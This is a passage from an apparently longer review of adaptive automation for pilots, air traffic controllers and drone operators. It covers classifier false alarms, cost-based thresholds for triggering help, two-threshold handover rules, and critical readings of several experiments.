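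In the table, the labels did not follow difficulty across the group. Either the five levels did not raise workload in the intended order, or the classifier did not detect that they did. The pilots rated their workload from 1 to 5 after every trial, and these ratings could help decide between the two explanations. Higher ratings went with larger flying errors in both sessions, which suggests that felt workload did vary and that the ratings reflected it. The best test would be to compare the ratings with the classifier's labels, but van Weelden and colleagues did not report how well they matched.

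The team suggests that the classifier may have failed because it was trained on different people and a different kind of load. In the original study, high workload meant flying while doing a memory task by ear, but in the new one it meant flying with a poor view. The classifier may have learned to recognise listening, or doing two things at once, rather than workload in general. The team recommends a short calibration for each pilot, which would bring back some of the work they had hoped to avoid.

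In the adaptive session, a constant label moved the simulator to one end of its range and kept it there. The classifier always rated five pilots "low", so they spent their last three trials at level 5, while two pilots it always rated "high" spent theirs in clear weather. If those two were coping well, the simulator gave them help they did not need and took away the practice they had come for.

On average, the adaptive session was no better or worse than the fixed one for flying performance, workload, engagement or simulator sickness. No pilot noticed that the session was adapting to them. Once the team had explained the difference, 10 of the 15 said they preferred the adaptive session, one of them because a pilot cannot prepare for what comes next, as in a real aircraft. This favours varied lessons, but randomly shuffling the levels would also provide variety. The team proposes using a sham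 session with shuffled levels as a control in future experiments.

### Why most activations can be unneeded

Suppose a classifier is better than either of these, and correctly identifies 85% of high-workload moments (its sensitivity) and 85% of low-workload moments (its specificity). It makes a decision every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. Suppose also that workload is actually high for 36 of these decisions (10%) and low for the other 324.

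| | Workload really high (36 windows) | Workload really low (324 windows) |
|---|---|---|
| **Help starts** | 31 needed activations | 49 unneeded activations |
| **Help does not start** | 5 missed activations | 275 correctly left alone |

The classifier is right 85% of the time, but 49 of the roughly 80 activations it triggers (61%) are unneeded. Low workload is nine times as common as high workload, so the small share of low-workload windows it misclassifies outnumbers the large share of high-workload windows it classifies correctly.

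An accuracy test can easily hide the problem. In the hour-long platoon mission, about half of the recorded samples were high workload. With an even split, the same 85% classifier would produce 153 needed activations and 27 unneeded ones, so only 15% would be mistakes. The only difference between the two hours is how often the person needs help. In the first example, where peaks are rare, reducing unneeded activations to one in ten of all activations while keeping sensitivity at 85% would require a specificity of about 99%.

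The table treats every window as a separate decision, which real systems do not quite do. The Communications Scheduler stayed on until the user had caught up with the texts, so one wrong reading could start a long spell of unneeded help. The hour would have fewer than 49 false starts, but each would last longer than ten seconds.

Users judge such a system by comparing it with how they feel. When it steps in, they learn that it has classed them as overloaded, and in this example they would usually disagree. Hinss and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch to test people's trust and perhaps make them stop using the system, though they add that researchers have barely studied the question. Soldiers might not notice the scheduler's mistakes for a while, because its unneeded help consists of messages they don't hear and, as the crew of flight 1951 found, it is hard to notice when something fails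 to happen.

### When an uncertain estimate justifies acting

A system that is mostly wrong when it acts can still be worth having. It depends on what the mistakes cost, which is what the threshold rule from Horvitz takes into account. Let *C* be the cost of unneeded help (the earlier *U*) and *B* the benefit of needed help (the earlier *M*, the loss from withholding it). Helping is better whenever *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

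*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*B* is the net benefit of help to a person who needs it, compared with no help. Even needed help has drawbacks, such as the mission messages that the platoon leaders did not hear, and the designer has to subtract these before setting the threshold.

In the example above, the probability that the person needs help is 31 in 80, or about 39%, after a "high" reading and about 2% after a "low" reading. If needed help does four times as much good as unneeded help does harm (*C* = 1, *B* = 4), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The system should then act on a "high" reading, even though it will be wrong more often than right. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50% and the system should not act on a "high" reading.

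Adding up the whole hour gives the same answer. Each needed activation adds *B* to the total and each unneeded one subtracts *C*. The totals below are relative to never helping.

| Policy | *C* = 1, *B* = 4 | *C* = 1, *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never help | 0 | 0 |
| Help on every "high" reading | +74 | −18 |
| Help all the time | −180 | −288 |

The classifier performs identically in both columns. The first column supports the Honeywell team's decision not to leave the scheduler on permanently, if the actual penalties are anything like these. In the second, a user is better off switching the system off, so doing so would not count as disuse.

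A designer facing the second column could require stronger evidence, such as two "high" readings in a row. If the errors were independent and workload stayed the same through both windows, two readings would raise the probability of need from 39 to 78%, well over the threshold, but would add a ten-second delay. Such errors are often not independent, however. If a classifier misreads a person's brain signals, it will probably misread them again ten seconds later, so a second reading adds very little. This may have happened with the two pilots whom the trainer rated "high" at every level.

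Horvitz also considered letting the system ask whether the user wants help. A question is usually less disruptive than unwanted help but less useful than immediate help, so the system does nothing below a lower threshold, acts above an upper one, and asks in between. This suits office software better than a platoon leader under fire, for whom the question is another interruption.

The Honeywell researchers' classifier treated high and low workload as equally likely and did not account for the harm mistakes cause. Dorneich and colleagues named both as priorities to address before real use. Their field experiment gives an idea of *B* in the formula, from the gain in counting and commanding squads under high load, but almost no idea of *C*. By the 2012 account, the low-load periods contained no low-priority messages, so a scheduler that came on by mistake had nothing to withhold.

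## How readily should help start? An air traffic control experiment

The threshold formula needs a figure for the harm that unneeded help does, and the Honeywell field experiment gave almost no indication of its size. Few studies of adaptive systems explain how they chose their threshold. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands gave the same people help at three thresholds. At the lowest threshold there were fewer conflicts and warnings, but people reported more effort and frustration, and their workload did not fall significantly.

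The task was a simplified version of air traffic control. At high altitude, controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than that unless one of them changes course. Participants looked for conflicts on a radar screen and resolved them by telling aircraft to turn. They could not change an aircraft's speed or altitude.

### A trigger based on decisions

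Most adaptive systems that deal with workload react after it has risen, but the Delft team wanted to prevent the rise. Controllers under pressure sometimes resolve one conflict in a way that creates another, which adds to their work. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the same experiment, cites a study in which participants introduced extra conflicts in 120 of 400 simulator runs.

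The software projected each aircraft's path in a straight line and counted the pairs that would come too close within five minutes. It counted again when a participant turned an aircraft. It also calculated the effect of four alternatives: turning either of the two conflicting aircraft left or right. If the participant's turn added more conflicts than the best of these four, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision. This comparison avoided penalizing participants for conflicts that no simple turn could have prevented.

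Help started after one, two or three self-complicating decisions, depending on the condition, and lasted 30 seconds. During that time a window listed proposed turns, and the screen highlighted the aircraft in any new conflict the participant had created. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. The system carried out any proposal they didn't answer, even if they had been too busy to look at it.

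To choose a proposal, the software gave each of the four alternatives a cost and took the cheapest:

cost = *w*₁*t* + *w*₂|Δψ| + *w*₃*d* + *w*₄*v* + *w*₅Δ*N*

Here *t* is the time until the two aircraft are closest, Δψ the size of the turn, *d* the distance between them at that moment, *v* the airspeed of the aircraft that turns, and Δ*N* the change in the number of conflicts. The time matters because a controller must watch a pair until they pass each other. The team tuned the weights (*w*) separately for aircraft that were crossing, overtaking or meeting head-on, so that the proposals resembled what experienced controllers do. But the formula scores one turn at a time and has no term for what the controller intends to do next.

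### What the three thresholds changed

Eighteen students and staff from the university's aerospace faculty took part. All had some experience with air traffic control from courses and earlier experiments, but none was a professional controller. The team excluded two people who performed much worse than the others.

After eight training runs, each participant worked through the same 15-minute scenario four times, once at each threshold and once without advice. The team rotated the map between runs so that nobody would recognise the traffic. The scenario had about 11 aircraft in the sector at a time and nine built-in conflicts, and it ran at twice normal speed. In every condition, the screen showed a warning 130 seconds before a conflict and added a sound at 60 seconds.

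At the lowest threshold, help was active 24% of the time, or about three and a half minutes per run. It was active for significantly less time at each higher threshold. The table compares each threshold with the runs without advice.

| | Help after one decision | Help after two | Help after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Significantly fewer | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
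| Imminent-conflict alerts | Significantly fewer (median 0, against 2 without advice) | No significant difference (median 2) | No significant difference (median 2) |
| Turns carried out | Significantly fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overall workload | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Even at the lowest threshold, participants created about eight conflicts on top of the nine in the scenario, compared with three when the software ran the whole scenario by itself. IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the gap to advice that participants rejected. Some of it may instead be due to timing, because help started only after a participant had made a self-complicating decision.

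The safety benefit was also limited to conflicts and alerts. Only one pair of aircraft in the whole experiment came closer than five miles, and that happened at the lowest threshold, after the participant had rejected a proposal. One event isn't enough to conclude that the help was dangerous, but participants kept all aircraft at least five miles apart when they had no advice.

Participants rated their workload every minute and filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after each run. Neither measure differed significantly between conditions. In the questionnaire, participants reported slightly less mental demand but more effort and frustration at the two lower thresholds, so the total changed little. The number of actions they had to take also changed little. At the lowest threshold they made fewer turns but had to accept or reject proposals instead. IJtsma and colleagues add that a physiological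 measure of workload could not distinguish these components. A system that relied on one might therefore fail to detect that its own help was causing the strain.

The evidence on people's attitudes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, more help decreased acceptance, but the results section describes the decrease as slight and nonsignificant. The median ratings were 7.5, 7 and 8 from the lowest threshold to the highest, where 8 means acceptable without improvement. Participants also accepted about 85% of the proposals. The paper reports no separate significance test for the rise in frustration, and it treats any result without one as not significant. With only 16 participants, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The participants' comments are better evidence that the frustration was real.

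In this experiment, raising the threshold to reduce the frustration would have removed most of the benefit. Waiting for three decisions did not significantly improve any measure in the table compared with giving no advice, and waiting for two reduced conflicts but not alerts. IJtsma and colleagues suggest that the best setting depends on how much weight the designer gives to workload, efficiency and safety, as well as on the sector, the traffic and the controller's skill. But participants complained mostly about how well the system recognised mistakes, which a higher threshold would not improve.

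### Why sound advice annoyed people

Participants complained most often that the advice interfered with their own plans. "Sometimes I had another plan in my head", one wrote. The experimenters saw participants put aircraft on conflicting courses and say that they knew about the conflict and would turn one of the aircraft again later. IJtsma and colleagues describe occasional "fights" with the automation when a participant had thought two or three actions ahead.

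An invented example shows how such a fight could start. Three aircraft are at the same height, each flying eight nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north. Both are 32 miles from the point where their routes cross, so they will collide there in four minutes. Aircraft C is following 16 miles behind B. The participant turns A 15 degrees to the right so that it will pass behind B, and plans to turn it east again after three and a quarter minutes so that it will pass in front of C.

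The table gives the closest distances in nautical miles, ignoring the time that aircraft take to turn.

| Course of aircraft A | Closest to B | Closest to C |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 11.3 |
| 15° right, and stays on that heading | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 15° right, then east again after 3¼ minutes | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 15° left, and stays on that heading | 5.9 | 18.6 |

The participant's plan keeps all the aircraft more than five miles apart, but the software assumes that A will stay on its new heading and predicts that A will pass 3.8 miles from C. A left turn would have created no new conflict, so the software records a self-complicating decision. At the lowest threshold, a window opens and proposes, say, a turn for C. The participant must read the proposal, see that it is unnecessary and reject it within 15 seconds. Otherwise C turns as well, and the participant has to work out whether A still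 fits between the other two.

The right turn gets A past B about a minute sooner than the left turn would, but the plan works only if A turns back between about 3.0 and 3.8 minutes after the first turn. If another conflict distracts the participant during those 48 seconds, A and C will come too close, and the advice would have been useful. When this period begins, the aircraft have the same positions and headings whether the participant has a plan or has made a mistake, so the software cannot tell from anything it measures whether the advice is needed.

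Switching plans takes effort even when the advice is better, because someone who has already worked out a solution and its next steps has to work out the next steps for the new one. IJtsma and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why participants preferred their own solutions in some cases where the automation's was better for the traffic as a whole.

### Three possible remedies

IJtsma and colleagues propose that a better system would infer what the controller intends. This would address the cause of the complaints, but the experiment doesn't show how well it could work. The team did not record which conflicts participants had created on purpose, so nobody can calculate how many interventions a system that knew their plans would have avoided. Such a system also couldn't be sure that the controller would carry out the plan in time. Without advice, participants typically had two alerts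 per run, so they left some conflicts until about two minutes before the aircraft would be too close.

Professionals' intent may also be harder to infer, because they probably make more elaborate plans than students do. IJtsma and colleagues expect this to make the frustration worse. But professionals may also make fewer decisions that trigger the help. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. According to TU Delft's *Context-aware adaptive automation in ATC*, a description of a doctoral project, current tools often still cannot infer users' intentions.

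Another proposal is to let controllers choose the level of support, which makes the system adaptable. A controller with a plan could then leave the advice off. The team did not test this, but the complaints about intrusion support it. An older finding they cite also supports it: students did worse with a tutoring program that gave immediate feedback than with one that let them decide whether and when to see it. But controllers might ask for help too late to reduce alerts, because only the earliest help did so, and a person who has not noticed a mistake has no reason to ask that early.

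IJtsma and colleagues consider it most promising to give controllers better information and leave the decisions to them. The screen could, for example, chart the distance at which each pair of aircraft will pass and the time until they do. This would avoid turning aircraft against controllers' wishes or having to guess their plans. But participants said they already knew about many of the conflicts they had created. For those conflicts, a chart would be less annoying than advice but would add no new information, so any benefit would have to come from conflicts they had overlooked. The experiment can't show the size of that benefit because the system highlighted new conflicts and proposed turns at the same time.

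### A European assistant for controllers

The CODA project (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) worked on the same problem with professional controllers between September 2023 and February 2026. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership that funded it, described an assistant that would predict both the traffic and the controller's mental state. If it predicted a problem, it might increase the level of automation, switch on extra tools or ask for the sector to be split into smaller ones. The version that controllers eventually tested did much less than this plan described.

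*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out the detailed design. It avoids the Delft problem mainly by keeping the assistant away from conflicts. The assistant may take on routine tasks, such as a change to the code by which radar identifies an aircraft, but any flight in a known or suspected conflict stays with the controller. It has three modes:

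| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Keeps every task |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take a task | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task | Can veto this or take the task back |

The mode depends on the traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state, each measured now and predicted for the near future. Like the queueing models of the 1970s, the design uses a higher threshold for increasing help than for reducing it. A condition must also last for a minimum time before the mode changes. If the estimate of mental state is missing or unreliable, the assistant may propose tasks but not take them.

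Veyrié and colleagues developed this design in three workshops with eight experienced controllers. An early version allowed five seconds for a veto, which controllers in the last workshop called "much too short". One comment was that ten seconds would be better and 15 better still. Delft's participants had 15 seconds and still complained, so more time alone is unlikely to be enough. The controllers also wanted to see mode changes several minutes ahead, and to be able to take back a task before the assistant had started on it.

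Hidden plans can cause trouble with routine tasks too. A controller may be holding back an instruction, perhaps to keep open the choice of which aircraft goes first, while the software detects only an unfinished task. Veyrié and colleagues expect the controller to reject the assistant's offer, veto its action or take the task back. That protects the controller's authority but leaves them to correct the assistant. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* describes the project's attempt to predict controllers' upcoming tasks, but a correct prediction that an instruction is coming would still not explain why the controller is waiting.

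In the main test, held in Madrid in March 2025, four professional controllers used a prototype in a realistic simulation. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. This result does not support CODA's earlier announcement, in July 2025, that the tests showed improvements in workload. The predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably close to what the team expected, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

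Four controllers are too few to establish any of these effects firmly. For technical reasons, the prototype assigned whole flights, rather than individual tasks, to the controller or the AI. The simulation therefore did not test whether restricting an assistant to routine tasks keeps it from interfering with a controller's plans.

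## Help that comes too early, too late or in the wrong place: supervising drones

At Delft, the software acted on any proposal that participants left unanswered. A cue gives less help, pointing to a problem but leaving the person to solve it. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) tested cues with students who supervised simulated drones. Drones took about twice as much damage when the cue pointed to the wrong place. The cue's timing made no significant difference to the damage, but it changed the mistakes people made. They more often put the problem off for too long after early cues, and seemed more likely to miss it altogether after late ones.

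### The task and the model behind the cue

Each participant watched five drones fly across a map towards their targets. The map had 18 circular hazards, and every four seconds one jumped to a new random position, so a safe route could become dangerous. To avoid a hazard, the participant could send the drone to another target or add a bend to its route. When a drone reached its target, the participant had to search a photograph for an object such as a ship or a car. The other drones kept flying during the search, but the participant could not steer them.

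The model that decided when to give a cue grew out of "fan-out", an estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. In its simplest form, each vehicle needs attention for a time *IT* and can then look after itself for a time *NT*, so the number is

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

If a drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for 40, one person can manage five. Later versions of this calculation also include the time drones spend waiting because the operator has not noticed them or is busy with another.

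Gartenberg and colleagues' model applied these ideas to one danger at a time. It used an eye tracker to measure how long the operator took to look at the drone, hazard or target involved, and how often they looked at unrelated objects. It also used the time between the drone first heading for the hazard and reaching it. Twice a second, the model turned these measurements into a probability that the drone would take damage. When the probability passed a threshold, the yellow hazard flashed blue. A related article, *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues, 2014), reported that such cues halved the damage rate compared with no cues.

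### A flash in the wrong place

In the first experiment, one group saw the correct hazard flash. For the other group, the model worked in the same way but a randomly chosen hazard flashed, so the number and timing of the flashes were similar. The team analysed data from 22 participants, who each did two ten-minute sessions.

| | Correct hazard flashed | Random hazard flashed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times drones took damage | 1.86 | 3.95 |
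| Participant looked at the flashing hazard | 61% | 25% |
| Participant looked at the drone in danger, its hazard or its target | 89% | 83% |
| Participant resolved the danger after looking | 97% | 87% |

The differences in damage (*F*(1, 20) = 6.89, *p* < 0.05), looking at the flash and resolving the danger were statistically significant. The difference in the third row fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough failure rate of 14% with correct flashes and 28% with random ones, which fits the doubling in damage.

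A random flash had only a 1 in 18 chance of marking the right hazard. Usually it was an unneeded activation in one place and a missed activation in another. The experiment had no group without cues, so it cannot separate the harm of a misleading flash from the loss of a useful one. In the 2014 experiment, correct cues halved the damage compared with no cues, and here they roughly halved it compared with random cues. This loose comparison between different experiments suggests that random flashes may have been little worse than no help, perhaps because participants learned to ignore them.

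Gartenberg and colleagues interpret participants' looking less often as a sign of lower trust, although they measured eye movements and didn't ask about trust. Ignoring random flashes was sensible, so it would not count as disuse. This behaviour also suggests that the harm from unneeded help, *C* in the threshold formula, depends on how easily people can ignore the help, since a flash on a map needs no reply but the Delft proposals did.

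### An early flash and a late one

The second experiment compared the model's cue with a simpler one that made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's path crossed it, regardless of where the operator was looking. On average, the simple cue appeared about 41 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard, and the model's cue about 27 seconds before.

```
early cue            late cue                               hazard
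|--------------------|--------------------------------------|
40.9 s               26.8 s                                 0 s
```

Among the 45 participants analysed, drones took damage an average of 2.70 times with the early cue and 3.77 times with the late one. The difference was not significant (*F*(1, 43) = 1.04, *p* = 0.31). Results varied so much between participants that the experiment cannot rule out a real advantage for the early cue. At Delft, IJtsma and colleagues found fewer alerts only with the earliest help.

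The eye tracker let the team sort the failures into three types and compare how common each was in the two groups.

| Type of error | What the operator did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing error | Never looked at the danger | Higher with the late cue, but not quite significantly (*p* = 0.07) |
| Time-out error | Looked too late to act | No significant difference |
| Delay error | Looked in time, dealt with something else and did not act in time | Higher with the early cue (*p* < 0.05) |

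The overall mix of errors differed significantly between the groups (*F*(2, 66) = 4.69, *p* < 0.05). In the first experiment, where both groups had the model's timing, the mix did not differ (*F*(2, 32) = 0.02, *p* = 0.98). This fits the idea that timing affects the type of error and accuracy affects the number. But the table compares shares, which add up to 100%, so a larger share of delay errors in one group means a smaller share of other errors. The two differences in the table are therefore not independent evidence.

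An early cue gives people time to do something else first. Participants took 7.3 seconds to act after looking at the early cue and 5.5 seconds after looking at the late one. With the early cue, they looked at a danger and then turned to another problem 12.2 times on average, compared with 5.3 times with the late cue. Postponing is often reasonable, but the operator has to judge how long the other job will take and remember to come back. For example, someone who starts a photograph search cannot steer any drone until the search is finished.

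Part of the difference in postponements may come from the number of cues. The simple system flashed for every danger, including those the operator would have dealt with anyway, while the model gave a cue only when it predicted a failure. The simple system's early cues were therefore unneeded more often and gave operators more chances to put something off.

With a late cue, the flash has less time to catch the operator's eye, but 27 seconds is still far longer than participants needed to act once they had looked. The model's cues may also have come at harder moments, because it was more likely to give one when the operator had been looking at unrelated objects. This could have raised the share of noticing errors even if the timing had no effect. A cleaner test would cue every danger and vary the warning time only between groups.

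Gartenberg and colleagues suggest using late cues in complex tasks that strain memory and early cues in simpler tasks where the main risk is failing to notice something. They also propose using both, with an early flash to draw attention to the danger and a later one to remind the operator to act. They did not test this combination, which would add interruptions. An eye tracker might limit the interruptions by allowing the second flash only when the operator had seen the danger but not dealt with it.

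The participants were undergraduates taking part for course credit. Gartenberg and colleagues expect trained operators to make fewer delay errors because they know how much time they have, and expect people to postpone less when a mistake has serious consequences. The sessions were also short. In the second experiment, damage differed significantly between the first ten minutes and the second, so performance had not settled. Systems that change the amount of automation may take even longer to settle. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes.

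### When to give a task back

A hazard stops flashing when the operator steers the drone away or the drone takes damage. The flashing does not take over any of the operator's work, so there is nothing to hand back when it stops. Ending help is harder when the automation has taken over a whole task.

De Greef and Arciszewski (2009), in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, distinguish help with a single missed item from general relief for an overloaded person. On a warship, the first kind might start when an unidentified aircraft comes within a set distance, and it can end once the aircraft is identified. General relief should end when the workload drops, but there may be no clear moment when that happens.

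The Honeywell team recognised that successful help can make a person seem ready to take the task back before they are. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) describe how this can become a loop, because taking the task back may add enough work to trigger the automation again. They feared that pilots would find this so distracting that they would switch the system off.

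In their experiment, six pilots did a tracking task while also managing fuel and watching gauges. They tracked significantly more accurately when control switched between pilot and automation every 15 seconds than when it switched every 60 seconds. Fuel management and gauge monitoring over the whole run did not depend on the cycle length. These results do not support the conclusion, drawn in both the paper's abstract and Inagaki's summary of the experiment, that switching too fast disrupts performance.

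The pilots may have worked harder to achieve this accuracy. They reported more time pressure and mental effort with shorter cycles, though neither difference reached significance (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08). Most of those who answered the final questionnaire also said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over.

The manual periods were as long as the automatic ones, so a pilot on the shortest cycle never had to track for more than 15 seconds at a time. Cycle length made no difference to tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. The extra errors on longer cycles came later, which suggests that short manual periods helped by giving pilots frequent breaks. The switches also followed a timetable, so the experiment did not test the less regular switching that a measurement hovering around a threshold would cause.

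### How two thresholds prevent repeated switching

Suppose a system measures workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reading is 15 points lower if the system's help was on just before it. With one threshold, help starts when the score reaches 60 and stops when it falls below 60. With two thresholds, help still starts at 60 but stops only when the score falls below 45.

| Time (seconds) | Score without help | One threshold | Two thresholds |
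|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50: stays off | 50: stays off |
| 10 | 62 | 62: **starts** | 62: **starts** |
| 20 | 64 | 49: **stops** | 49: stays on |
| 30 | 63 | 63: **starts** | 48: stays on |
| 40 | 65 | 50: **stops** | 50: stays on |
| 50 | 62 | 62: **starts** | 47: stays on |
| 60 | 58 | 43: **stops** | 43: **stops** |
| 70 | 54 | 54: stays off | 54: stays off |

The single threshold causes six handovers in a minute, although the task's demands hardly change between 10 and 50 seconds. The system reacts to the effect of its own help. Using two thresholds reduces the number of handovers to two.

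The gap between the thresholds has to be large enough. Let *S* be the starting threshold, *E* the stopping threshold and *h* the number of points that help takes off the score. If the demands of the task are steady, repeated switching cannot occur when

*S* − *E* ≥ *h*

Help stays on if the score without it would be at least *S*, because the score with help is then at least *E*. When the score with help falls below *E*, help stops and stays off, because the score without it is below *S*. In the example, the two thresholds are 15 points apart and help lowers the score by 15 points. With a stopping threshold of 55, the gap would be only 5 points, and the system would switch just as often as with a single threshold.

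A designer therefore needs to know how much the help reduces the score. The reduction will vary between people and tasks, and the gap needs an extra margin to allow for random variation in the measurement. But a larger gap keeps help on for longer, which leaves the person out of the task for longer.

Scallen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a minimum time between handovers of a task. With the single threshold in the example and a minimum of 30 seconds, help would start at 10 seconds and stop at 40. It could not restart until 70. This also reduces the handovers to two, but it leaves the person without help at 50 seconds, when the score is 62. If the high demand continued, help would switch on and off every 30 seconds. The minimum time limits how often the system switches but does not remove the cause. A designer could apply it only to stopping, so that help can still start at once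 in an emergency.

Adaptive automation can respond to how performance is changing as well as to its level. Montgomery's *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* compared a fixed performance threshold with a rule that also required performance to keep changing beyond it. The second rule gave better performance without heavy use of automation. There was some evidence of fewer mode errors, but people did slightly worse on a secondary task.

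### A simulation of give-back rules

Rusnock's *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (2013) used a computer simulation to compare minimum times with separate thresholds for stopping the automation. The simulated operator watched a map for changes and a video from an unmanned ground vehicle for threats. Rusnock based the model on a study of 150 people doing these tasks, but no people used the adaptive version. The model's average workload scores correlated closely with the participants' ratings (0.93). Rusnock and Geiger addressed the same question in a later journal article, *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Automation Revoking Strategies on Cognitive Workload* (2017).

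The automation took over the map task when the workload score reached 24. Under one rule, it kept the task for a minimum time, which ranged from 1 to 30 seconds, before checking whether the score was below 24. Under the other, it checked ten times a second and returned the task when the score fell below a stopping threshold, which ranged from 5 to 24. The table shows the range of average scores across six versions of the task.

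| Rule | Average workload score |
|---|---|
| No automation | 10.6 to 20.6 |
| Help lasts at least 1 second | 8.2 to 13.0 |
| Help lasts at least 10 seconds | 5.1 to 11.3 |
| Help stops below 22 | 9.6 to 16.0 |
| Help stops below 5 | 8.8 to 13.1 |

In all six versions, even a one-second minimum lowered workload more than the lowest stopping threshold did. A minimum of five seconds or more brought the score into Rusnock's target range of 1.5 to 7.5 in five of the six, which no stopping threshold achieved. Most of the gain came within the first ten seconds.

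Stopping thresholds between 10 and 22 gave almost identical results, probably because the simulated workload jumps whenever a task begins or ends. It can drop from above 24 to below 10 in one step, crossing all of these thresholds at once.

Longer help also reduced situation awareness in the simulation, so Rusnock recommends stopping thresholds when awareness matters more than low workload. But the two measures of awareness were the share of map changes that the operator identified and the time the operator spent watching the map. Both leave out periods when the automation had the task, so longer help lowers them almost by definition. A real operator might still watch the map during those periods, or might need time to catch up afterwards. The simulation results also don't include the number of handovers, so they can't show which rule best prevents repeated switching. Rusnock left rules that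 combine a minimum time with a stopping threshold to future work.

Real workload measurements can also lead a system to end help at the wrong time. De Greef and Arciszewski studied eight Dutch naval officers and assistants in simulated missions. In the harder missions, the participants responded more slowly and left more ships and aircraft unidentified, but they did not rate their workload significantly higher. The researchers think the participants kept the work manageable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One participant said he should have given the maximum rating much of the time, because he had not finished all the work. A system that relied on such ratings could return tasks to someone who was already leaving work undone, so de Greef and Arciszewski recommend measuring performance as well.

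## Forced and voluntary handovers: an experiment with Army pilots

Thresholds and minimum times determine when a task is handed over, but not whether the person has a say or is told why. In 2025 the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied both questions with 24 Army pilots. Its report, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), recommends that pilots approve each handover and that displays leave out explanations of the automation during demanding work. The evidence for pilot approval is fairly good, but the evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks because several scores in the report favor them.

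### A task model in place of bodily signals

The pilots, who had an average of 2,590 flight hours, sat at a desktop computer and did four simplified cockpit tasks at once. They pressed a button when a warning light came on, tuned a radio when a recorded voice used their callsign, kept a drifting circle over a square, and switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the program, which descends from one NASA published in 1992. Its automation can take over any of the four tasks. The team set it to score about 80% (85% on tracking the circle), slightly better than a novice, so that pilots would not do best by handing over everything.

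The system decided when to help based on estimated workload, not bodily signals. The team had modelled all 192 possible task combinations with IMPRINT, Army software that estimates workload from how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. The simulation followed a script, so the system could look up the workload score for the current combination and project it five seconds ahead. If the score rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task whose removal would help most. If it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task to give back.

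Two pilots facing the same lights and radio calls therefore got the same score, even if one found them easy and the other was struggling. Vogl and colleagues chose this method because they consider it not yet feasible to base reliable decisions on noisy bodily signals. So the experiment tests how a system should carry out a handover once it has been triggered, not how well the system can detect that a person needs help. A less accurate trigger could change the results in either direction, because pilots would gain more from being able to refuse help but would also have more bad suggestions to refuse.

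Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handover and display. In the voluntary sessions, the switch for a task turned red to suggest handing it over or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. In the forced sessions, the system made both changes itself, and the pilot could not start or reverse them. This was stricter than the Delft system, whose users had 15 seconds to reject a proposal.

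In half of the sessions, an extra panel explained the automation by showing the estimated workload and the limits at which it would act. The panel also gave pilots some control over how the automation made its decisions. In the other sessions, pilots could track what the automation was doing only by looking at the switches.

### What the team concluded

The team grouped its measures into three sets, for workload, situation awareness and trust, and ran an overall test on each. The table gives the effects as Vogl and colleagues interpret them. The statistic η² is the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for, after excluding consistent differences between pilots.

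| | Explanatory panel | Voluntary handovers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (η² = .35, *p* = .002) | No significant effect (η² = .07, *p* = .205) | Significant (η² = .29, *p* = .006) |
| Situation awareness | Lower (η² = .29, *p* = .005) | Higher (η² = .58, *p* < .001) | Significant (η² = .24, *p* = .012) |
| Trust | No significant effect (η² = .11, *p* = .098) | Higher (η² = .34, *p* = .002) | Not significant (η² = .10, *p* = .131) |

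All the significant effects are large by a common convention, which counts an η² of .14 or more as large, but their sizes are only rough estimates because the experiment had 24 participants.

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. According to the team, workload was highest when pilots had the panel and had to decide on every handover, which gave them more to read and do. They rated awareness best with voluntary handovers and no panel, and worst with forced handovers and the panel. For forced handovers with the panel, the report lists workload as reduced in a summary table but elevated in the conclusion.

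### Scores that point the other way

The averages for each kind of session raise a more serious problem. The team reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table below restores the original sign, so higher scores mean better performance.

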